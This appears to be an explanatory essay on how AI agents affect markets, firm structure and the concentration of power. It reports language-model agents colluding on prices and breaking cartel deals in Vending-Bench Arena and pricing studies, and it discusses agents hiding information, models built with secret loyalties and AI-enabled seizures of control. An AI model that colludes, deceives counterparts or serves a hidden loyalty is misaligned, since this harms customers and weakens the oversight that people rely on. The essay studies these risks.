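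Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call the general danger a "race to the bottom". People have long gained by having someone less desperate for a deal bargain for them, but they could only choose from the negotiators available. A company can set an AI agent's preferences much more freely, so both sides may make their agents too willing to walk away.

Their survey mostly lists questions that economists have not answered. One is what happens to prices when agents shop for people. If the agents' mistakes are random and independent, and each buyer is small, the mistakes cancel out. If many agents share a bias towards one marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want. Agents could also make markets more competitive, because they can compare more sellers with little effort. Another question is whether a provider could profit by selling agents that are good at jointly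 keeping prices high. Researchers have made the most progress on how agents set prices.

### A price floor for three vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' simulation, several models run vending machines at the same location. The summer 2026 test involved Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In TechCrunch's account, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

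Some invented figures show why. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split evenly if prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three sellers makes 65 cents on 100 bottles, or $65 a day. A seller that drops to $2.14 makes 64 cents on all 300, or $192, while the others make nothing. The next day they cut their prices too, and competition may push the price down to $1.50, where nobody makes a profit. In that case, the seller that undercut gains an extra $127 once and loses $65 on every later day.

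Whether that is worth doing depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. Keeping to the floor forever is worth 65/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth about 3 × 65, ignoring the penny, and nothing afterwards. Each seller does best to keep to the floor if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,

which means that δ must be at least two-thirds. For *n* equal sellers, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, so it is one-half for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

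Shops that change prices daily meet this condition easily, because a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today. Slow detection makes a cartel harder to sustain. If rivals take *k* days to notice a price cut, the shop that made it earns the extra profit for *k* days, and δ*ᵏ* has to be at least two-thirds. A known end date is even worse for the cartel, because on the last day there is no future profit to lose and everyone undercuts. The shops then have nothing to protect on the day before, so they undercut that day too, and so on back to the first day.

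Sol also had a reason to cheat that most businesses don't have, because each model's task was to make more money than the others, TechRepublic reports. In a price war all three earn nothing, so whoever undercuts first keeps its $192 lead. A real shop would rather make $65 a day alongside its rivals than beat them once and then earn nothing. Real cartels may therefore last longer than the Arena suggests.

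According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The other two models in Opus 5.5's four games did not collude either. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, won three of those games without colluding, with an average balance of $10,530.

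Earlier Claude models have colluded to varying degrees. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Fable 5 then formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, and was the only model to initiate collusion in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (Andon Labs).

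### High prices without a single message

The Arena agents could at least talk to each other. In other experiments, agents have kept prices high without exchanging a word.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from their own profits, can learn to charge high prices, punish a rival that cuts its price and then return to the high price. Other researchers later found that similar results can arise simply because the programs have not tried enough alternatives. Q-learning needs long training, which limited its use in real shops.

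Language models don't need that training. Sara Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no way to communicate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) explains that prices in this experiment quickly rose above the competitive level, the price sellers would charge if each cared only about profit in the current round. Prices rose further when the prompt warned against undermining profitability than when it mentioned that lower prices sell more.

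Fish and colleagues then rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about price wars, and let the agent choose again. It chose higher prices, so concern about retaliation, which sustains the $2.15 floor in the arithmetic above, seems to be part of the cause.

Real competitors will not all use the same agent with the same instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, which were agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

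| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for four and five sellers fit the theory that larger cartels are harder to sustain. The result for three sellers does not, although those agents took longer to settle on a price.

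Using models from different providers may do little to reduce collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from four providers. When all four sellers ran Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with normal competition. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT captured none, but only because its prices rose above the monopoly level and drove customers away. On average, markets with a mixture of models were not significantly less collusive than markets with only one.

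Lee and Keppo et al. varied different things, which may explain why their findings on whether variety protects customers seem to conflict. Lee's sellers had the same goal and information, and only the model differed. In Keppo et al.'s two-seller markets of language models, the largest reductions came from differences in goals and data. The goals and data that companies give their agents may therefore matter more than which provider they use.

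The seller that raises the price may profit less than its rivals. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to open with a high price, and the others priced a few cents below it. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. A regulator that fined whichever company started the increase would often fine the one that gained least of the three.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the way a company connects the model to its shop also matters. Agents that set a price every round after seeing rivals' past prices could keep prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that updated their pricing only every 25 rounds, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price. The retailer could therefore reduce the risk by giving its agent less data on rivals. But when the two kinds of agent competed,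 one sometimes set a high price for the other to undercut slightly, and both prices stayed above cost.

All of these markets were small and simulated. The best field evidence is a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, summarised by Lee, of older pricing software at German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, margins rose at drivers' expense after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. Assad and colleagues had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted it. A second study found repricing patterns on Amazon that were consistent with collusion. Neither study involved language models.

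Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. A warning in the prompt lowered prices only part of the way to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding another active seller lowered them most. The agents had not colluded very strongly to begin with, since only about 5% of runs under the more collusive prompt went above the monopoly price. But the results suggest that a retailer should not rely on an instruction alone, and that a competition authority may do more good by making it easier for new sellers to enter the market.

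### What competition law covers

If three real companies agreed by email to charge at least $2.15, competition authorities could treat it as ordinary price-fixing. They would find it much harder to act against agents that reached the same price by watching one another. American competition law generally requires an agreement between the firms. British and EU law require an agreement or some other form of coordination, and allow a company to respond independently to its rivals' prices. Customers could therefore pay close to the monopoly price without anyone breaking the law.

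Most American cases so far have concerned rivals that use the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the first appeal decision on such software, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not broken competition law by licensing it from the same company (Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*). According to the legal site Mondaq, the plaintiffs needed to allege more than that several hotels had signed up with one supplier and that prices had then risen.

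The US Department of Justice did better against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage settled without admitting liability. The proposed settlement restricts its use of landlords' non-public data, including data less than a year old, according to Wiggin's *2025 antitrust round up*. The settlement would last seven years and not bind courts in other cases (Mondaq). Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case, although they took data away from only one of two sellers.

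Three states have also passed laws on pricing algorithms. California's law, signed in October 2025, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York forbids landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse data from several landlords, even if the data are public. RealPage has challenged that law as unconstitutional. Connecticut's ban on rent-setting software makes an exception for public data about competitors (Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*).

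Legislators wrote these laws with specialised pricing software in mind. Two clothing shops that separately ask the same language model for prices, and share no private data, would be hard to prosecute under any of them. Prosecutors in California would still need to show a conspiracy or coercion, and the other two states' laws cover only rents.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Companies can also harm one another without gaining anything from it. Suppose 100 firms each face a 5% chance of making a disastrous decision. On average, five will fail, whether they decide separately or all follow the same AI model. But the chance that all 100 fail together could be as high as 5% if they follow the same model, while it is practically zero if they decide independently.

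| How the 100 firms decide | Chance that 20 or more fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| With ten unrelated models, each used by ten firms | 8.6% | Practically zero |
| With one model | 5% | 5% |

The middle row shows the risk of relying on a modest variety of models. Having ten models almost rules out a total collapse, but 20 firms fail if any two of the models fail, and that is more likely than the failure of one particular model.

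A single board has little reason to worry about this, because its own risk is 5% in every row. A retailer would be foolish to choose a less popular model with a 6% chance of error. Yet suppliers and banks might prefer some retailers to choose such a model, because they could survive five failed customers much more easily than a hundred.

Advice that is right for one company can do harm if many follow it. Suppose a foreign city offers new clothing chains a total profit of £6 million a year, before each pays £1 million for a warehouse and local staff. If an agent recommends the city to only one chain, that chain makes £5 million. If similar agents recommend it to ten chains and they split the profit equally, each earns £600,000, pays £1 million and loses £400,000. To advise a chain well, an agent would have to estimate how many of its rivals had received the same recommendation.

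Hadfield and Koh point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, but a retailer that entered the wrong country could not get out of its leases so quickly.

Such failures are more likely when models behave similarly, and the evidence on how similarly they behave is mixed. In the Kickstarter tournament, most versions of GPT-5 ranked the projects almost identically. In Lee's research, models from four providers set prices very differently, but they were small models that used little or no reasoning. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly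 correlated even across providers, so better models might lower each firm's own risk while increasing the risk of a shared failure. None of this research directly measured whether models recommend the same acquisitions or countries.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act the same way in a crisis, making it worse. It also said trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. The retailer can check for itself more easily by putting the same case to models from two or three providers and looking more closely at any recommendation that its rivals' agents would probably make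 too.

### Mediators between agents

Agents can also fail because they coordinate too little. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents and found that ordinary coordination failures often ended in bankruptcy.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose a mediator between the companies that deploy agents. The mediator, which could be the platform where the agents meet, would change the rules, payments or information so that each company's self-interest led to a better result for all of them. Their argument uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

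In their first example, two companies use agents to negotiate a contract. Each can choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second company can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which improves its bargaining position. If both choose strong models and nobody uses the tool, the first company's payoff is 3.91 and the second's is 4.23. But the first company could get 4.84 by switching to the cheap model, and the second could get 5.04 by switching to the cheap model and adding the tool. When both act on these incentives, each ends up with 3.90.

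If the platform bans the tool, both companies still choose the cheap model, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85, raising the total from 7.80 to 8.47. The second company is slightly worse off, though, so it would probably oppose the ban unless the first shared some of its gain.

A mediator can sometimes get a better result by promising a payment that it never has to make. Suppose a platform mediates between two companies' agents, which must each choose between free text and a structured format. If both use free text, the first company gains 5 and the second gains 3. The structured format reverses those payoffs, and each company loses 2 if the formats differ. The platform promises the first company a bonus of 6 if it uses free text and the second does not. Free text is then the first company's best choice whatever the second does. The second company can work this out, so it also uses free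 text, and the platform pays nothing. A fairer platform could toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Each company then gains 4 on average, and neither can do better by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

These examples work because the mediator knows everyone's payoffs and can enforce its rules. A real platform would have to estimate the payoffs, and might ban a useful tool if it got them wrong. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that bans can hold back innovation or encourage companies to get round them, and that in open-source or decentralised systems, often nobody could impose a payment. A platform that charges for every use of its service could impose one much more easily.

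They also measure welfare as the sum of the payoffs to the players, which are the companies that deploy the agents. If a mediator applied that measure to the three vending machines, it would recommend the monopoly price and stop Sol from undercutting it. The sellers would be better off, but their customers, who are not players in the game, would pay more. A mediator that recommended prices to competitors would also closely resemble the shared software that American states have started to restrict. To protect customers, the mediator would have to count their losses as well, and sellers would then have little reason to join its platform.

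## Local knowledge and the limits of central direction

A mediator between companies has to know what each of them would gain or lose. The planner of a whole economy would need to know this about every firm and household, and economists argued for much of the last century about whether that was possible. The argument matters again because of AI, and it applies to companies as well as governments, since a retailer with 500 shops also has to choose which decisions to make at head office.

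### Hayek's argument and Lange's reply

In 1920, Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not use resources efficiently, because factories and land would have no market prices without private ownership. Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them for anything that ran short and lowering them for anything that piled up, much as a market does.

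Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" that the planner's real difficulty was a lack of knowledge. Much of what matters to a decision is known only to people on the spot. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and a shop manager knows that the school across the road is changing its uniform. Such knowledge soon goes out of date, and people often cannot put it into words. An experienced buyer may feel that a cloth will wear badly but be unable to explain how she knows.

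Prices let people use local knowledge without anyone collecting it. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce.

In his last contribution, published posthumously in 1967, Lange wrote that his answer to Hayek had become much simpler because a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second. But a faster computer does not supply the numbers that go into the equations, and Hayek had mainly asked where the planners would get them.

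### Computing, gathering and telling the truth

A central planner has to compute a plan, gather the knowledge it depends on, and give people a reason to report that knowledge truthfully. AI makes the most difference to gathering the knowledge.

Ordinary software already does much of the computing. A retailer that sends 1,000 products to 500 shops has half a million quantities to set, which is manageable if the costs are simple. All-or-nothing choices, such as whether to open a shop at each of 30 possible sites, are harder. Those sites allow more than a billion combinations, though software can usually find a good one without trying them all.

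Local knowledge used to be much harder to gather, because so much of it was in conversations, paper files and people's heads. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI makes existing records easier to use, extracts skills from recordings of experts at work, and finds patterns that no person would notice. They suggest that Walmart's head office, with detailed sales data from every shop, can now know more about local tastes in ice cream than a shopkeeper does.

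But AI cannot record what nobody knows yet. The retailer can only find out whether people in a foreign city will pay £150 for its coats by offering them at that price. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering such facts.

Getting managers to report truthfully is a separate problem. Suppose the retailer has 100 spare coats, worth £3,000 to its Leeds shop and £2,000 to its York shop. If head office sends them to whichever manager claims the higher value, both will exaggerate. Head office could instead charge the winning shop's budget the amount the other manager claimed. If both report truthfully, Leeds wins, pays £2,000 and gains £1,000. If York claimed £3,500 to win, it would pay £3,000 for coats worth £2,000 to it. Neither manager gains by lying, provided they don't collude. This method is an auction, so head office has solved the problem by reintroducing a price.

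AI can help by checking claims against sales records. It also makes such auctions more practical, because people no longer have to value every option themselves. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) reports on research in which online workers described the kinds of task they liked. A language model used those descriptions to rank large sets of tasks more accurately than people ranked smaller sets.

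However, an agent that knows what its user wants can also hide it. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents may withhold information about a customer to get a better price. The retailer can order its own agents to report everything to head office, but a supplier's agent still has good reason to conceal the lowest price it would accept. AI therefore eases the reporting problem more within a company than between companies.

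### When central ownership pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model builds on Grossman and Hart's view of ownership as the right to decide whatever contracts leave open. In the simplest version, a head office works with two shop managers. They first agree who will own the shops. Each then decides how much effort to put into the business, for example into learning what local customers want. Afterwards, they divide the proceeds according to what each contributes.

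A manager who owns her shop could still earn something from it if talks with head office failed. That strengthens her bargaining position, so she gains more from learning about her customers. If head office owns the shop, she has no such income to rely on and makes less effort to learn about them.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument, a shop manager should own the shop if she cannot pass her knowledge on to head office. Head office cannot run the shop without her, so taking ownership would weaken her incentive without strengthening its own.

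Once AI can record the knowledge, head office can own it along with the shop and coordinate the two shops. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could produce alone. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could produce 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60% for central ownership to be better. A smaller gain can suffice if head office's own effort matters enough.

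Head office also needs the capacity to use what it knows. With *N* similar shops, of which it can process information about only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose the retailer has 500 shops and α is still 0.2. If head office can keep track of only 100 of them, coordination must multiply the value of effort about sixfold. If AI lets it keep track of all 500, coordination needs to raise that value by just over 20%.

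The sixfold figure probably exaggerates the obstacle, because the model compares owning every shop with owning none. A real retailer that could coordinate only 100 shops would own those and franchise the other 400. A company can also own a shop without making all its decisions, for example by letting the manager choose the stock.

Recorded knowledge also goes out of date, so someone has to keep learning. *Labor as Capital* describes how companies can use AI to capture how employees work and turn their expertise into capital that the company owns. A manager who expects this may keep her best methods to herself, which brings back the problem of truthful reporting. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that central control may leave people with less reason to develop their skills, and add that it could concentrate political power.

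### What retailing shows so far

Head offices took decisions away from shops long before language models existed. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central staff chose what each shop would stock.

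Small retailers lost market share over the same period. According to figures Brynjolfsson and Hitzig collected, American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share of the sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because large chains also gained from bulk buying and cheap imports, and a chain can grow without taking decisions away from its managers. The Mrs. Fields and Walmart examples are better evidence, but they involve frequent decisions about dough and stock, much like the retailer's decisions about coat deliveries. The board already made the decision to enter a country. For that decision, AI matters more for getting local knowledge to the directors than as a reason to move authority.

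### Knowledge can also move outwards

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much unwritten knowledge is already at head office. In a franchise, the manual already sets out many local decisions, and head office has the skill in marketing and supply chains. If AI gives a restaurant owner head office's skill in forecasting demand and managing stock, she may not need the franchise.

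Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where shops depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb answers that platforms such as Shopify already provide payments, logistics and analysis to independent sellers who make their own business decisions. He also doubts that a model of one company can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

Whether AI helps small firms catch up with large ones probably depends on the kind of knowledge involved. A language model trained on public text can give any shopkeeper a decent grasp of pricing or stock control, but not access to a large retailer's sales records. So AI could help small firms catch up on general business skills while large firms keep their lead in private data.

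Goldfarb's argument also depends on capable AI remaining widely available, which in turn depends on competition between providers and on regulation. Even then, some decisions will stay local for practical reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rare situations with little data, machines that must react faster than a signal can travel, and laws that require a person to decide. They expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy as AI improves.

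### Make or buy

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that using a market costs money, because someone has to find suppliers, negotiate and check that they deliver. Managing the work inside a firm costs money too, so a firm should grow until organising one more task in-house costs as much as buying it from outside.

AI agents can search, bargain and monitor cheaply, so Shahidi and colleagues expect them to shift the boundary between what firms make and what they buy. The researchers do not predict whether firms will make more or buy more, and they leave out changes in production costs. If only the cost of using markets fell, firms would shrink, but agents can also make firms easier to manage.

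Suppose the retailer needs photographs for its website. Its own studio would cost £500,000 a year to run and £60,000 to manage. Outside studios would charge £450,000, but finding them, negotiating and checking their work would cost another £150,000.

| Effect of AI agents | Own studio | Outside studios | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £560,000 | £600,000 | Own studio |
| Market costs fall by 80% | £560,000 | £480,000 | Outside studios |
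| Market and management costs both fall by 80% | £512,000 | £480,000 | Outside studios |
| Market costs fall by 20%, management costs by 80% | £512,000 | £570,000 | Own studio |

Equal percentage cuts favour buying here because market costs were larger to begin with. The firm can grow only if it starts out buying. If outside studios charged only £400,000, the retailer would use them before it had agents, because buying would cost £550,000 in total and its own studio would cost £560,000. With the savings in the last row, its own studio would cost £512,000 and outside studios £520,000, so it would bring the work in-house.

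The costs of using the market may also fall by less than a company expects once everyone has an agent. Shahidi and colleagues note that easily sent job applications have already swamped employers. If every retailer's agent asks 300 studios for a quote, the studios may ignore most requests or charge for answering them.

Firms still need to own some assets even when bargaining is easy. If an outside company builds a warehouse designed entirely for the retailer, the retailer can then demand lower fees, because nobody else wants the building. A sensible builder foresees this and may refuse the job, because any contract will have gaps that the retailer could exploit. The retailer may therefore own its warehouse even if it buys photography from another company.

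Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect larger firms. Agents can share information almost instantly and need not dislike work, so two old limits on firm size may weaken. A firm can also use what one agent learns to improve all the others. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms, each active in many industries.

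How one measures a company's size also matters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted billion-dollar companies with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this prediction while discussing centralisation, but Goldfarb says it could equally mean radical decentralisation. Such a company would be large by value but tiny by headcount, and it might buy nearly everything from others.

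### Albania's AI minister

Governments have made bolder announcements about AI than most companies. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He presented the system, Diella, as a remedy for corruption. It began as a state agency's chatbot and uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en* (Pérez, 2026).

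Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 the court rejected a request from 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the decrees behind the appointment. The court held that the lawmakers lacked standing and that the provisions had no independent constitutional effect for it to review. It also stressed that using AI cannot create or transfer public powers, or replace accountability. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that the decrees create no new ministry. Diella's ministerial title alone therefore gives it no power to award a contract.

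The procurement system is mostly still a plan. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë, siguri*, a government account of the reform, Rama says Albania is ready to start building it. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers, so businesses would no longer have to collect documents, and would help with specifications, budgets and the assessment of bids. The same account says people will continue to make the decisions. On that description, Diella is an adviser, unlike Kazakhstan's SKAI, which has a vote.

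The economy minister set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Rama has also promised a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, as 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports.

Rama reported that Albanian purchases negotiated directly, without a prior notice, fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. But most of that period came before Diella, and the new system does not exist yet, so the fall is not evidence of AI's effect. Investigators are looking into an alleged bid-rigging scheme at the agency that developed Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns the agency and is not evidence that Diella rigged anything.

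Bid-rigging would also be hard for the planned system to handle, because the bidders do not report their costs truthfully. Suppose three builders could each build a road for €800,000, but agree that one will bid €1 million and the others more. Even a system that ranks the bids perfectly will choose the €1 million bid. The public registers may confirm that all three companies have paid their taxes, but they do not show what the road would cost to build. Diella could flag the price by comparing it with the prices of similar roads, and an official would then have to decide whether to cancel the tender.

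## How control could become concentrated

Any system that gives head office or a ministry more information about local conditions also gives more power to the people who direct the system. With AI agents, that power could go to the companies that supply the models, or to the executives and owners who give the agents their orders. Competition could also push organisations to hand over so many decisions to agents that people lose control without anyone planning it.

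### Depending on a few providers

A provider can gain power over its customers only if many organisations rely on a few models and let them make important decisions. The provider must then withdraw, change or steer its model, and customers must be unable to switch before this harms them.

Many organisations rely on a few models. Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Competition authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares. These three alone give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, and a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 under the American merger guidelines of 2023. The estimate is a year old and comes from an investor in Anthropic. The ranking can also change quickly, since Menlo put OpenAI at 50% and Anthropic at 12% in 2023.

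On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers who used them lost access until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. An agent that relied on one of these models to make 400 decisions a day would have missed 7,600 in those 19 days. But the order covered only those two models, so customers could switch to older ones or to a competitor's.

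That ability to switch is the weakest part of the argument about providers. Suppose each day without its agent costs the retailer £50,000, so a 19-day gap costs £950,000. Keeping a second provider's agent ready for £100,000 a year is worthwhile if the chance of such a gap is above about 10.5% a year. The retailer could also keep an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best of these are some months behind the leading models, but no provider can take back a copy the retailer already has.

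Switching is less useful against quiet steering, because the retailer has to notice the steering first. The retailer could test every new version of its model on the same 100 past cases and look for shifts in the advice. This would catch a general change in priorities but could miss a secret loyalty.

Competition law can stop a provider from buying its rivals or shutting them out, but it works slowly. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge decided on remedies nearly five years later, in September 2025. Governments might also struggle to restrain very large providers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion, which is more than the American economy produces in a year.

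### Leaders who no longer need cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize control of a country. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed only the leader, nobody would be left to refuse. Davidson and his colleagues add that the head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, or let only a small group use the systems that are best at planning, persuasion and hacking.

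Executives also depend on their employees' cooperation. At WorldCom, an American telecoms company, internal auditors uncovered $3.8 billion of false accounting in 2002. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The staff sided with him against the board, so employees' power doesn't always restrain the chief executive.

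Suppose the retailer's chief executive wants to hide a loss from the owners and needs ten people to help, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 65%. If eight of the ten are replaced by agents that never do, the chance falls to 19%. If the eight agents instead run on one model that has a 10% chance of refusing, they all make the same choice, and the chance is 27%. The owners are therefore much less protected than they were with ten people, even when the model is as likely to refuse as each person it replaced.

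The argument about replacing staff applies well to companies, but the argument about seizing power mostly doesn't. A chief executive with a thousand obedient agents still cannot stay in office by force. The owners can dismiss her, and courts and police will enforce their decision, whereas the leader of a successful coup controls the police. Exclusive access to powerful AI is also mainly a concern with AI companies, because an ordinary retailer rents the same models as its competitors.

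A chief executive can take control of a company only if its owners fail to stop her, which is the least likely step in this scenario. Owners are most likely to fail where they have little power to begin with. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its shares, so the other shareholders cannot vote him out. At such a company, employees who can refuse orders are one of the few remaining checks.

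Some workers' rights also weaken as agents replace staff. In Germany, employees get half the seats on a company's supervisory board if the company has more than 2,000 staff in the country, but only a third if it has between 500 and 2,000. A retailer that cut its German workforce from 2,500 to 1,500 would reduce its workers' formal power as well as their ability to refuse orders. Legislators could fix this by basing the share of seats on revenue instead of headcount.

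Boards can replace some of the lost resistance. Models tend to favour the manager they report to, so the agent that checks the accounts should report to the directors who oversee the audit. Davidson and his co-authors recommend setting rules against misuse, auditing systems for secret loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider.

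AI can also help outsiders check on companies. A pension fund with three analysts could have agents read the accounts of a thousand companies, and a trade union could check a claim that a shop has to close. But outsiders need records, and executives decide much of what a company publishes. A shareholders' right to inspect the instructions a company gives its agents would help more than a better model for reading its annual report.

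Leaders may also continue to need people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a chief executive will still depend on some staff who could refuse her orders.

### Losing control without anyone taking it

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system tried to seize power and AI capabilities never jumped suddenly. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people, as companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A culture that made its members unproductive could not compete with others for long. Once AI can do the work, these pressures to serve people weaken.

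The losses then reinforce one another. People who earn no wages have less political influence, and a government that doesn't depend on their taxes has less reason to protect them. AI systems also produce a growing share of the culture that shapes whether people find this acceptable. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that this could happen even if every AI faithfully followed its operators' goals.

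The retailer could contribute to this without wanting to. If a competitor's agents choose shop sites in an afternoon and the retailer's directors take three weeks, the competitor gets the best sites. To keep up, the directors stop discussing each site and let their own agents choose, and after some years nobody at the company knows how to choose a site. Taking the job back would then mean hiring and training new people while the competitor kept expanding.

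How concentrated control becomes depends on how large an advantage delegation gives. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One hands every decision to AI agents, while the other keeps people in charge and grows more slowly.

| How much the fully automated company gains on the other each year | Cautious company's share of their combined size after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
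| 2% | 45% | 40% |
| 5% | 38% | 27% |
| 10% | 28% | 13% |
| 20% | 14% | 3% |

If companies that delegate to agents have a 2% advantage, a cautious company is still a serious competitor after 20 years. If they have a 20% advantage, it has almost disappeared, and its owners would probably have started delegating long before then. Most of the real businesses that agents have run so far have lost money, so the pressure to delegate strategic decisions is still weak. It is probably stronger for pricing and stock control, where agents do better and speed matters more. A law requiring human approval of certain decisions at every company would remove the cautious company's disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

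### Whether owners and voters could still give the orders

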